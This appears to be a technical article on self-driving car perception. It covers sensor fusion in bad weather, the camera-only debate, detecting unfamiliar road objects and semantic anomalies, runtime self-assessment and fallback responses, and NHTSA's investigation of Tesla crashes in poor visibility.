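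Researchers have recently tried to make the weights depend on conditions. MoME, a 2025 design that Iqbal and colleagues describe, has separate decoders for camera data, lidar data and the two combined, and chooses between them for each possible object. It reportedly performs more steadily than ordinary fusion when a camera drops out or lidar loses some of its beams. *RAF* (2026) combines camera, lidar and 4D radar, and deals with weather that obscures only part of the camera's view, a problem that earlier methods using all three sensors had not addressed.

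Much of this work still depends on simulated weather. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), a study of vehicles that share sensor data, replaced lidar with 4D radar in one existing system and added radar alongside lidar in another. It used simulated fog and rain because no public benchmark combined 4D radar, all-round coverage and realistic weather simulation. Simulated fog contains only the effects its programmers thought to include, so good results in it are weaker evidence than good results on a foggy road.

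### When redundancy helps

The chance that a camera and a radar both miss a pedestrian is the camera's miss rate multiplied by the radar's miss rate among pedestrians the camera has missed. Suppose the camera misses 1% of pedestrians and the radar misses 2%. If their failures are independent, both miss one pedestrian in 5,000. But if the radar misses half the pedestrians that the camera misses, both miss one in 200, which is 25 times as many.

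A second camera adds little protection against glare, since the sun can blind both. A sensor that works differently helps more. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, uses thermal cameras, which detect body heat and can pick out a pedestrian in the dark or in fog.

Sensors that rely on different physics can still fail together. They may share a power supply, a clock or a faulty alignment. One may also be trained on labels from another, as in a scheme like RSS-Net, where a camera model labels the radar data. If the camera model does not recognise a fallen mattress, the radar network never gets a label for one and may learn to ignore it, even when the mattress returns a strong echo.

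### Driving with cameras alone

Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021, according to Lambert's *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (2026), and its driving software relies on eight cameras. Waymo's latest system has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of microphones. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called lidar a "fool's errand", and Waymo's chief executive has wished him good luck without it, according to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026).

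Musk argued in a post in August 2025 that radar and lidar make a car less safe, because when their readings conflict with the cameras' the system has to choose between them. The argument has some merit. Radar does produce ghosts, which are detections of objects that aren't there, and a car that braked for every one would endanger the traffic behind it. If engineers cannot tell ghosts from real objects, removing the radar may well improve the car.

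As a general argument it is much weaker. If the software has accurate error rates for each sensor in the current conditions, an extra sensor cannot make its decisions worse on average, since it can always give that sensor no weight. Extra data does harm when the software's estimate of a sensor's reliability is wrong, as in the fog example above. That is a reason to improve fusion, or to leave out a sensor until it works. Removing the radar does not remove the uncertainty. If the camera then misses a stopped lorry in fog, the car has no conflicting reading from another sensor and so gets no warning.

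Cost is a better argument for cameras. They are cheap enough to fit to millions of cars, whose recordings help train the software. Waymo says the hardware for its latest system costs under $20,000 a vehicle. That may be acceptable for a robotaxi that works all day, but it would add a lot to the price of a family car.

There is little direct evidence. In October 2026, Musk said that hard-to-see pets, such as "grey kittens", were limiting the hours of Tesla's robotaxis at night (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night*). Lambert replies that lidar and radar can handle this. He is probably right about lidar, which supplies its own light. Radar is more doubtful because a kitten's weak echo could easily merge with the kerb's in a broad beam.

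The Oxford night drives are consistent with Musk's admission, but they tested place recognition, and a car that locates itself accurately can still hit a pedestrian. American regulators are investigating Tesla crashes in poor visibility. These crashes also fit the case against cameras, but they do not show that radar would have prevented them.

Waymo's low crash rate does not settle whether self-driving cars need radar and lidar either, because its cars also differ from Tesla's in their software, maps and operating areas, and most Teslas have a human supervising. Waymo's cars have also driven into floodwater and closed freeway lanes despite their extra sensors. A fair test would train the same system with and without radar and lidar, drive both versions in the same bad weather, and count missed objects and needless braking. Neither company appears to have published such a test.

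A camera-only car could be safe in fog if it slowed down or stopped whenever its cameras became inadequate, but it would be out of service more often than a car with radar. Tesla's limits on night driving work this way, although fog, unlike nightfall, is often unpredictable.

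## Recognising objects and scenes the model was not trained on

Even on a clear day with every sensor working, a perception model can label a mattress in the road as part of the road, because it has no class for mattresses and has to use one of its existing labels. Researchers have built many detectors that try to flag such objects as unfamiliar, even if they cannot name them.

### Why a new object gets a confident label

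Many perception models perform semantic segmentation, which means giving every pixel of an image a class. Models trained on Cityscapes choose between 19 classes, such as road, car and person. For each pixel, the network computes a raw score zₖ, called a logit, for every class k. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

These probabilities always add up to 1 across the known classes, which leaves no probability for an object outside them. Suppose a model with three classes gives a patch of mattress a logit of 6 for road, 2 for car and 1 for person. Softmax turns these into a 97.6% probability of road. Logits of −4, −8 and −9 would give the same 97.6%, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. A patch that looks very little like road can therefore still get a high road probability if it looks even less like a car or a person.

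Training tends to make networks overconfident. The usual training penalty keeps shrinking as the probability of the correct class approaches 100%, so it rewards greater confidence. Many networks are also built from units whose outputs grow in proportion to their inputs, so confidence can rise as an input moves further from the training data. *Fool Me Once* (Williams, Gadd and colleagues, 2021) lists both among the causes of overconfidence. In its example, a standard network confidently labels a pedestrian's shirt as sky. The paper's own network had not been trained on pedestrians so close, so even an object from a familiar class can be out-of-distribution.

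### Noisy data and lack of knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. In darkness or heavy rain, a pedestrian and a post may produce the same few grey pixels, and more training cannot recover the missing detail. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and suitable training data can reduce it. The mattress is an epistemic problem, since a few thousand labelled images of mattresses would probably fix it.

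Williams and colleagues describe uncertainty about unknown classes as largely irreducible. That is reasonable if it means that engineers cannot collect examples of every object that might fall from a lorry, although they can usually collect examples of any particular object.

A model's confidence should also match its accuracy, a property called calibration. Suppose a model labels 1,000 objects. For 600 of them, its average confidence is 95%, but only 540 labels (90%) are right. For the other 400, its average confidence is 70%, but only 240 labels (60%) are right. The gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points, and their weighted average, called the expected calibration error, is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

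Engineers can often reduce this overconfidence by dividing every logit by a constant called the temperature. A temperature of 2 would lower the confidence in the mattress example from 97.6% to 82%. But they choose the temperature using familiar objects, so the correction may not hold for new ones. If the model above also labelled 100 mattresses as road, each with 95% confidence, its accuracy at that confidence would fall from 90% to 77%.

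Even a perfectly calibrated model's confidence may not help find its errors. A model that gave every label 80% confidence and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong labels.

### Scores from logits and from several networks

The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability. Its anomaly score for a pixel is

A = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

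The detector flags every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold. The mattress scores only 0.024, so the detector would miss it at any practical threshold. But an ordinary pixel on the boundary between road and pavement may score 0.5.

The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as the gaps between them:

E = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Logits of 6, 2 and 1 give an energy of −6.0, while logits of −4, −8 and −9 give +4.0, although both sets produce the same softmax probabilities. High energy suggests that the input resembles no known class. The score relies on familiar objects tending to have large logits, which ordinary training does not require. Some methods therefore train the network to produce high energy on unfamiliar examples.

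An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately. If pₘ is the list of probabilities from network m, and p̄ is the average over all M networks, their disagreement is

D = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

where H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ measures how spread out the probabilities are. Suppose two networks both give a pixel a 50% chance of being road and 50% of being pavement. D is then 0, which points to an ambiguous image. If one gives 99% road and the other 99% pavement, the average is still 50–50, but D is 0.92, which points to a lack of knowledge.

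An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computation of a single network. Networks trained on the same pictures can also make the same mistake, so they may all label the mattress as road. Williams and colleagues cite evidence that such uncertainty estimates get worse as the data become less familiar, which is when the car needs them most.

### Distance from familiar examples

Inside a network, each patch of an image becomes a list of numbers called a feature vector. Similar-looking patches tend to have similar vectors, so a patch far from all the training examples is suspicious. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance from a class with average vector μ and covariance matrix S:

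d = √[(v − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (v − μ)]

With a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations between the patch and the class average. The anomaly score is the patch's distance to the nearest class.

PixOOD, one of the strongest recent detectors, combines distance with logits. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe how it works:

1. During training, the software summarises each class by 1,000 typical feature vectors.
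2. For a new patch, it finds the distance to the nearest typical vector of each class and pairs this with the class's logit.
3. It calculates how well the pair fits the class, as a likelihood ratio r꜀.
4. It looks up F꜀(r꜀), the share of the class's training patches that fitted no better.
5. The anomaly score is 1 − max꜀ F꜀(r꜀).

If a patch fits its best class only as well as the worst-fitting 2% of training patches, its score is 0.98. PixOOD needs no examples of strange objects, so engineers can adapt it to a new setting with ordinary images alone.

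### Training with unfamiliar examples

Engineers can also show the network unfamiliar objects during training, usually by pasting them into road scenes. One method adds a penalty whenever the network's probabilities for a pasted object are uneven:

L = L(known) − λ · (1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(outlier)

L(known) is the usual penalty for mislabelling known classes, K is the number of classes, and λ sets the strength of the extra penalty. The extra penalty is smallest when every class gets a probability of 1/K. It is intended to make a network trained on pasted sofas and giraffes give low-confidence predictions for a mattress too.

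A model trained on road scenes with unfamiliar objects pasted in may learn to recognise the pasting instead of the objects. A pasted object often has sharp edges and different lighting from the scene around it, unlike a real mattress lying in the road. In *Fool Me Once*, the Sense-Assess-eXplain project's main work on recognising unfamiliar objects, Williams and colleagues blurred the edges of each pasted crop and matched its colour and brightness to the background. They also pasted road scenes into other road scenes, so that a pasted edge was no longer a reliable sign of an unfamiliar object.

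The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet, a large and varied image collection. The researchers did not use its labels, so some of the supposedly unknown images contained cars or people. To limit the effect of these images, the researchers ignored the 20% of "unknown" feature vectors that most resembled known ones during training.

The network learned through a contrastive loss, which pulls some feature vectors together and pushes others apart. For a known patch a, it is

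L(a) = −Σ_b log [ exp(vₐ · v_b / τ) / Σ_c exp(vₐ · v_c / τ) ]

Here b runs over the other known patches, c runs over all other patches, known or unknown, except the ignored ones, and τ is a constant. The loss falls when known patches resemble one another and differ from unknown ones. It does not push unknown patches to resemble one another, because unknown objects, such as a giraffe and a sofa, can have little in common. A small extra network then learns to turn the feature vectors into an anomaly score.

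On pasted test objects, the overlap between the flagged and true areas, measured as in the gravel-path study, was 0.16 with maximum softmax and 0.51 with the contrastive loss and improved pasting. Much of the gain came from the pasting method, since the same loss with cruder pasting reached only 0.30 and a simpler loss with the improved pasting reached 0.41.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether rejecting unfamiliar pixels removes errors in real photographs. They used the 1,000 images that the maximum softmax network had segmented worst, which biases the comparison against that network but not between the other methods. When each method rejected 40% of pixels, theirs labelled the rest most accurately, with an overlap about 0.2 higher than the others. The others had to reject 70% to 80% of pixels to do as well. These images were unusually hard, but a car that had to discard 40% of its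 view probably could not continue.

### Masks that no class claims

Newer segmentation networks do not classify each pixel separately. They propose a set of masks, each covering a region of the image and each with its own class probabilities. If mask q covers pixel x with strength m_q(x), between 0 and 1, and gives class k a probability p_q(k), the anomaly score is

A(x) = 1 − maxₖ Σ_q p_q(k) · m_q(x)

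A pixel of ordinary road might have a road mask strength of 0.98 and a class probability of 0.99, giving a score of 0.03. If the same mask has a strength of only 0.10 on the mattress, and no other mask covers it, the mattress scores about 0.90. Mask strengths, unlike softmax probabilities, do not have to add up to 1, so a pixel can have a low strength in every mask. The network can still fail by extending the road mask over the mattress.

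*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) adds a small branch to such a network. The branch examines only the patches with high anomaly scores, taking neighbouring patches into account. To train it, the researchers moved familiar objects, such as those from the roadside, onto the road in more than 6,000 images. A detector that relies on unusual textures would treat a cone in the lane, which is a hazard, the same as a normal cone beside the road. The extra images raised the detector's average precision on one benchmark from 92.1% to 94.1%.

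### What the benchmarks measure

*Fishyscapes* (2019) introduced a two-part benchmark. Static contains Cityscapes images with pasted objects, and Lost & Found contains real hazards that researchers placed on roads and photographed with a similar camera setup. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) has an anomaly track for objects of unknown classes and an obstacle track for anything lying on the road, known or unknown. RoadAnomaly is a smaller set of photographs of unusual dangers.

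Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall, and 100% is perfect. The other main measure is the share of normal pixels that the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of anomalous pixels.

A detector with a low false-positive rate can still wrongly flag many pixels. Suppose an image has a million normal pixels and 1,000 anomalous ones. A detector that finds 95% of the anomalous pixels and has a 1% false-positive rate flags 950 pixels correctly and 10,000 wrongly, so its precision is under 9%.

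The table gives average precision (per cent) from the comparisons by Mu and colleagues and in *OoDDINO* (2025), which uses a large object-detection model to refine pixel scores. PEBAL (2022) is an energy-based method trained on images with outlier objects pasted in.

| Method | Fishyscapes Static | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly | SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
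| Maximum softmax | 26.8 | 40.3 | – | – | – |
| PEBAL | 92.1 | 58.8 | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.1 |
| *OoDDINO* | 95.3 | 93.1 | 85.6 | 94.5 | 87.1 |
| PixOOD | – | 93.6 | 68.9 | 88.9 | 96.4 |
| LARAD | 98.0 | 77.8 | 96.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 |

Methods have improved greatly since 2022, but none is best on every benchmark. PEBAL scored 92% on pasted objects but only 5% on real obstacles, which suggests that results on pasted objects are a poor predictor of performance on the road. LARAD has the best score on the anomaly track but falls well behind on Lost & Found, which contains many tiny, isolated objects. Mu and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on the surrounding layout. LARAD also wrongly flagged a carriage and some distant mountains.

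### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these tests score only the road and its immediate surroundings. Scored this way, a small version of PixOOD that de Martino and colleagues ran on the original Lost & Found images had an average precision of 87.5%. When they scored the whole image, it fell to 0.2%, because the detector flagged so much of the buildings, plants and sky. The lower figure understates how well the detector would serve a car, which can ignore anything flagged in the sky, but the higher one overstates it, because the benchmark supplies the outline of the road and a car has to find it for itself.

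Pixel scores also do not account for distance. An object 75 metres away fills about 1/25 as many pixels as the same object at 15 metres, so a detector can score well mainly by finding nearby objects. A car braking at 6 m/s² from 108 km/h needs 75 metres to stop, so detecting an object at 15 metres would be far too late.

Reported accuracy and speed may come from different settings. De Martino and colleagues made PixOOD run at 75 frames a second on a small computer suitable for vehicles, about 18 times faster than before. That speed was measured on images 640 pixels wide, whereas the 87.5% came from images 2,048 pixels wide. Shrinking the larger image to 640 pixels wide would reduce a 20-pixel-wide obstacle to about 6 pixels, less than half the width of the patches that the network analyses.

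The main benchmarks also use single images, so they do not show whether a detector flags an object consistently from frame to frame. Researchers have started to build video benchmarks, and *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes newer work that separates individual unknown objects and extends the task to 3D scenes. None of the standard scores measures whether an object matters for driving, so a plastic bag and a concrete block of the same size count equally, even though a car can drive over only the bag.

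### Familiar objects in unfamiliar arrangements

A self-driving system can misinterpret a scene even if its perception model detects every object correctly. A Tesla driver following a lorry loaded with traffic lights once filmed the car's display, which showed a stream of traffic lights flying towards the car. The lights were real and the model detected them correctly, but the system mistook them for signals to drivers. Researchers call scenes like this semantic anomalies. An uncertainty score for each object may not help, because each object is familiar.

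In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) recreated the scene of a lorry carrying traffic lights in a driving simulator. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a written list of items such as "traffic light on a truck", and a language model judged whether any of them might confuse the car. The system flagged 84% of the lorries carrying lights, but it also raised an alarm on 46% of observations in drives with ordinary traffic lights.

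A conventional uncertainty detector caught 63% of the lorries and raised false alarms on about 4% of the same ordinary observations, which is arguably a better balance. The language model caught 94% of the pictures of stop signs on billboards, compared with 13% for the detector. The scoring favoured monitors that raise many alarms, because a single alarm while the lorry was in view counted as a success. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 20% of observations, the language model's false-alarm rate in the lorry drives, would have a 59% chance of catching a lorry that was visible for two seconds.

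Many of the errors came from incorrect descriptions in the written list. When Elhafsi and colleagues supplied correct descriptions, the monitor caught every lorry and its false-alarm rate with ordinary traffic lights fell to 15%. Vision-language models don't need the written list because they take images as well as text.

In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) tested 32 vision-language models on whether photographs of traffic were anomalous. The most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 85% of the time but took 25 seconds per image. They then had an older Gemini model describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather before judging each image, which raised its detection rate from 62% to 90%. The researchers trained a much smaller model on its labels, many of which people had corrected.

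Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a small model to check five-second stretches of video. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, tested whether the car's action suited the scene. Their model processes the video up to a cutoff before the outcome, predicts what a car should do, and compares that prediction with what the car did. Braking for a stop sign on a billboard therefore counts as an anomaly, but driving past it does not.

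| Study | Test material | Anomalies caught | Normal cases flagged | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusnicki and colleagues, small trained model | Real photographs | 91% | About 3% | 0.08 s |
| Runwal and colleagues | Hazard-perception test clips | 77% | 47% | 0.5 s |
| Adejumo and colleagues | AI-generated video | 77% | 12% | 47 s |

At 50 km/h, a car covers about 7 metres in half a second and about 650 metres in 47 seconds. The slow monitor is therefore useful only for reviewing recordings, at least on current hardware. In a version of the test with hand-marked decision times, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are the most dangerous cases.

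Runwal and colleagues say their system meets their target of 80% precision, but that figure comes from still photographs of road surfaces, 79% of which showed damage. On video, only 38% of its alarms were correct. Compressing the model to save memory cut its detection rate on video to 11%, even though the compressed version had done well on photographs.

The small model trained by Brusnicki and colleagues looks by far the most promising, but its training and test images came from the same collection, which can raise a model's score considerably. A model trained by Adejumo and colleagues scored 94% when training and testing used different versions of the same scenarios, but only 74% on new kinds of scenario.

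Anomalies also made up half of its test set, far more than in real driving. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Waymo study in which 11 kinds of rare scenario made up 0.03% of the data from 6.4 million miles. If anomalies were that rare, a million images would contain 300. The model would detect about 270 of these and wrongly flag about 30,000 other images, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

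### The arithmetic of false alarms

A detector that checks 10 frames a second checks 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, it produces 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds, which is too many for a car to slow down each time. To produce only one an hour, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.003%.

One remedy is to raise an alarm only after several consecutive detections. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of three errors in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million. False alarms would fall to about one every 28 hours, and real alarms would come only 0.2 seconds later.

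But errors in neighbouring frames are correlated. A car at 50 km/h moves only 1.4 metres in the tenth of a second between frames, so a shadow that looked like an obstacle will look almost the same in the next frame, and the network will probably make the same mistake. Suppose a false detection has a 90% chance of recurring in the next frame. The 360 false frames then form about 36 runs an hour, each lasting 10 frames on average. Requiring three consecutive detections removes only 19% of the runs, which leaves about 29 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one an hour would require about 35 consecutive detections, or 3.5 seconds, during which the car would travel nearly 50 metres.

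Runwal and colleagues propose a filter of this kind but do not measure its effect. Their five-second clips start two seconds apart, so consecutive clips share three seconds of video, and two alarms in a row would be much weaker evidence than two independent ones. Filtering also removes some correct detections. If a detector finds a real obstacle in 90% of frames and its misses are independent, it finds the obstacle in all of the first three frames only 73% of the time.

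A more promising filter keeps only detections that could affect the planned path. If one in ten of the 29 false alarms remaining each hour lies on that path, the filter would reduce them to about three an hour. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives some evidence for a simpler version that discards detections outside the road. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, its method's false-positive rate at 95% detection was 24.5 percentage points lower than that of a similar method.

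A path filter can also discard a real hazard. A ball between two parked cars is off the path until it rolls out, so the filter has to keep anything that could reach the path before the self-driving car has passed. On a narrow street lined with parked cars, that may include most of what is in the camera's view.

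## How a vehicle judges its own performance and responds

A detector of unfamiliar objects covers only one way perception can fail. Perception can also fail because the car loses track of its position on the map, a lens is dirty, or fog hides familiar objects. The car has no correct answers to check its perception against while it drives, so it has to estimate how well it is performing from indirect evidence, such as its record on the same street or a disagreement between two sensors. The driving software then has to decide whether that evidence justifies slowing down, asking for help or stopping.

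### Predicting performance from past drives

Some places cause repeated failures. A long blank wall gives localisation software little to match against its map, and tree shadows at one corner may regularly confuse a pedestrian detector. A car that records where such failures happen can expect them there.

Suppose yᵢ is 1 if localisation worked on an earlier pass i and 0 if it failed, and wᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the conditions on that pass resemble today's. A simple estimate of the chance that localisation will work is

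p = (1 + Σ wᵢyᵢ) / (2 + Σ wᵢ)

Adding 1 to the successes and 2 to the total passes keeps the estimate from reaching 0% or 100% when there is little evidence. For example, a car might have driven a street successfully on all 16 passes in dry weather but on only one of four in rain. If every pass counts equally, the estimate is 18/22, or 82%. If it is raining today and each dry pass gets a weight of only 0.05, the estimate falls to 2.8/6.8, or 41%. That might be a good reason to switch to radar before reaching the street.

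*Learn from Experience*, a 2018 paper by Corina Gurău and colleagues at the Oxford Robotics Institute, tested software that predicts how well an object detector will work at each place and then decides whether to offer automated driving there. In tests on 60 kilometres of city driving, the software made fewer wrong decisions to offer or refuse automated driving when it used records of past performance. Its predictions improved further when it also took into account how closely past images resembled the current one.

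On a street the car has never visited, the formula gives 50%, which only reflects a lack of data. Building the record also requires identifying which past passes failed. Engineers can do this after a drive by labelling images or running slower, more accurate software, but that takes effort. Even a perfect record on a street doesn't rule out failure if conditions there change, for example because of a flood.

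### Checking sensors against each other

Comparing sensors can reveal problems that no record would predict. A large disagreement, such as one caused by a false lidar echo in fog, is obvious in a single reading, but small persistent errors take longer to find.

Suppose the camera software puts the car's speed at 14.3 metres a second and the wheel sensors put it at 14.0. If the gap between them normally varies around zero by about 0.2 metres a second, a single gap of 0.3 is unremarkable. But the average of 25 readings has a typical error of only 0.2/√25, or 0.04 metres a second. If the gap averages 0.3 over those readings, it is 7.5 times the typical error, and something is almost certainly wrong. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Neighbouring readings usually share some of their error, so in practice the check needs more readings.

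Either sensor could be wrong, since wheels can slip on ice and camera software can mistake a passing lorry's movement for the car's own.

Some checks, such as the landmark comparison kRadar++ uses to reject doubtful positions, need only one sensor. A missing position is usually better than a wrong one, because the planner can slow down or temporarily rely on another sensor when it has no position.

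### Measuring visibility and dirt on the lens

A camera can estimate visibility from the way fog reduces contrast. If an object has contrast C₀ close up, its contrast at distance d is

C(d) = C₀ · exp(−ζd)

where ζ is the same fog constant as in the lidar formula. Two similar objects at distances d₁ and d₂ are enough to find ζ without knowing C₀:

ζ = ln(C₁/C₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

Suppose lane markings have a contrast of 0.38 at 10 metres and 0.14 at 30 metres. If contrast decays exponentially with distance, the decay rate ζ is 0.05 per metre. Visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, is then ln(20)/0.05, or 60 metres.

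This works only if the markings are equally bright and the fog is even. The software will underestimate visibility if the farther markings are badly worn, and overestimate it if thicker fog lies beyond them. Glare needs a different test, such as counting the pixels that have reached their maximum brightness.

Dirt on a lens stays at the same pixels while the scenery moves, so software can look for it by measuring how much each pixel changes over a few hundred frames and marking the patches that barely change. Clear sky barely changes either, so it helps to compare a marked patch with the view from an overlapping camera. The problem is brief if the car can wash the dirt off. NHTSA makes a similar distinction in its questions to Tesla about poor visibility, noting that wipers can deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness.

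Engineers can also train a neural network to recognise degraded images, but like any other perception model, it depends on its training data. If those data contain plenty of fog but little airborne dust, the network may fail to recognise images of a dust storm as degraded.

### Monitoring consistency over time

A runtime monitor checks the driving system during operation and can trigger a fallback. Many rely on simple physical facts. A pedestrian 20 metres ahead cannot vanish in a tenth of a second or jump five metres sideways. If the pedestrian disappears from the object list and nothing has moved in front of them, the detector has probably missed them.

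In *Failing to Learn* (2018), Manikandasriram Ramanagopal and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared a detector's output in consecutive frames, and in the left and right images of a stereo camera. They treated any object detected in one image but not the other as a suspected miss, and a second model predicted which of these were real misses. They trained the second model only on computer-generated scenes, but it reached an average precision of about 90% on real recordings.

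That result covers only suspected misses. If the detector misses an object in every frame and in both cameras, the monitor has no inconsistency to detect. Monitors that check the car's actions could in principle catch such cases, but the one Adejumo and colleagues tested missed more than half of them.

Like a backup sensor, a monitor also needs some independence from the system it checks.

### Choosing a response

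An assessment is useful only if it changes what the car does. The main options suit different problems:

| Response | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The problem does not affect the planned path | The assessment may be wrong |
| Slow down | The car can see less far than usual | Traffic behind may not slow, and some hazards are no safer at low speed |
| Switch sensor | Another sensor works in these conditions | The second sensor may be failing too |
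| Ask for remote help | The car can wait safely and a person can judge the scene from its images | Replies are slow when many cars ask at once |
| Hand over | An attentive driver has time to react | The driver may be distracted or the warning late |
| Stop | A safe place is within reach | The car may block traffic or another vehicle may hit it |

The choice depends on the cost of each response as well as on the chance that perception has failed. Suppose stopping has a cost s, and continuing has a cost h if perception really has failed. If the probability of failure is p, stopping has the lower expected cost when

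p > s/h

Suppose the harm from a failure, h, is 1,000. Stopping beside a quiet kerb might do harm of 1 on the same scale, so the car should stop there once p, the chance of failure, exceeds 0.1%. Stopping in a live freeway lane might do harm of 50, which raises the threshold to 5%. A car that estimates a 1% chance of failure should therefore stop if it is beside the kerb, but in the freeway lane it would do better to slow down and leave at the next exit.

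This reasoning needs calibrated probabilities. If the monitor reports 1% when the true probability is 10%, the car on the freeway will keep going when it should stop.

The rule for returning to normal driving also matters. If a car slowed down whenever visibility fell below 80 metres and sped up again at 81, patchy fog would make it repeatedly brake and accelerate. A stricter condition for speeding up, such as 100 metres of visibility for several seconds, avoids this. A car can also stop correctly and then set off too soon, as Waymo's cars did in the school-bus cases the company reported to NHTSA.

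### How visibility limits speed

In fog, a car should be able to stop within the distance it can see. At speed v, with reaction time t and braking at a, it needs to satisfy

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

where d is the visible distance. The highest safe speed is

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With 60 metres of visibility and braking at 7 m/s², an automated vehicle that reacts in 0.5 seconds must stay below about 92 km/h to stop within the distance it can see, while a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react must stay below about 73 km/h.

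Driver-assistance software that relies on the driver as its fallback should choose its speed for the driver's reaction time. Suppose it instead chooses 92 km/h because it can react in half a second, but it then fails to detect a stopped lorry and the driver has to brake. The car covers about 39 metres before the driver reacts, has 21 metres left for braking, and hits the lorry at about 68 km/h.

Even 1.5 seconds is realistic only if the driver is watching the road. A distracted driver who needs five seconds would have to stay below about 38 km/h, unless the car began slowing by itself. A warning about fog is therefore much more useful than a warning about the lorry, because it can come as soon as visibility falls, before there is an obstacle ahead.

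These speeds are upper limits. A person may barely make out a large dark object at 60 metres, but a detector may need it to be closer. If the car can reliably detect a stopped vehicle only at 30 metres, its limit falls to 62 km/h. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², the limit with 60 metres of visibility is 72 km/h.

The car also has to notice the fog early enough to slow down. If it can see about 60 metres in a fog bank, enters at 108 km/h and brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it will still be going 92 km/h after covering that distance. A weather report or a warning from a car ahead would let it slow down before it reached the fog.

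### The costs of stopping

A stationary car in a fast lane is itself a hazard. A following driver at 108 km/h who needs 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² takes about 109 metres to stop. If visibility is 60 metres, that driver cannot brake in time to avoid a car stopped in the lane.

In 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, with its driver assistance engaged, before a fatal rear-end collision (Lambert, 2026, *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*). A very similar death had occurred in Florida a few weeks earlier. Whatever made these cars stop, the crashes show why a vehicle should not automatically stop whenever it is uncertain.

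A car can ask for remote help instead of guessing or giving up, but this works badly when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly one-third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation that a backlog formed, and slow replies added to the congestion, according to a Waymo statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

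A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose 40 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, or 80 requests a minute in total. If the cars send 100 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes seven and a half minutes to reach a worker. During that time the car may be blocking a junction, perhaps along with other robotaxis that are also waiting. Stanford CIS points out that some cars were blocking others, so clearing a jam may require moving them in a particular order. Remote workers may not manage this if they deal with each car separately.

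Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported that Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. Waymo then updated the fleet to cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should reduce requests for human checks, but it also means that some crossings go ahead without one. The change is an improvement if the cars had mostly been requesting checks at junctions they could already handle. The large number of successful crossings suggests this but does not prove it.

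### The Tesla visibility investigation

Tesla's FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to take over when the cameras can no longer see well enough, and needs a clear warning in time to act. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD's degradation detection software fails to give that warning.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after receiving reports of four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

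NHTSA had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one, by the time it closed this stage in March 2026. According to its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed the degradation detection system as part of its move from combined cameras and radar to cameras alone, which began in mid-2021. Tesla sent the system to new and existing cars as a software update.

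Tesla began work on an improved version on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report to NHTSA about a fatal crash in November 2023. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the work, although that is not stated in the summary.

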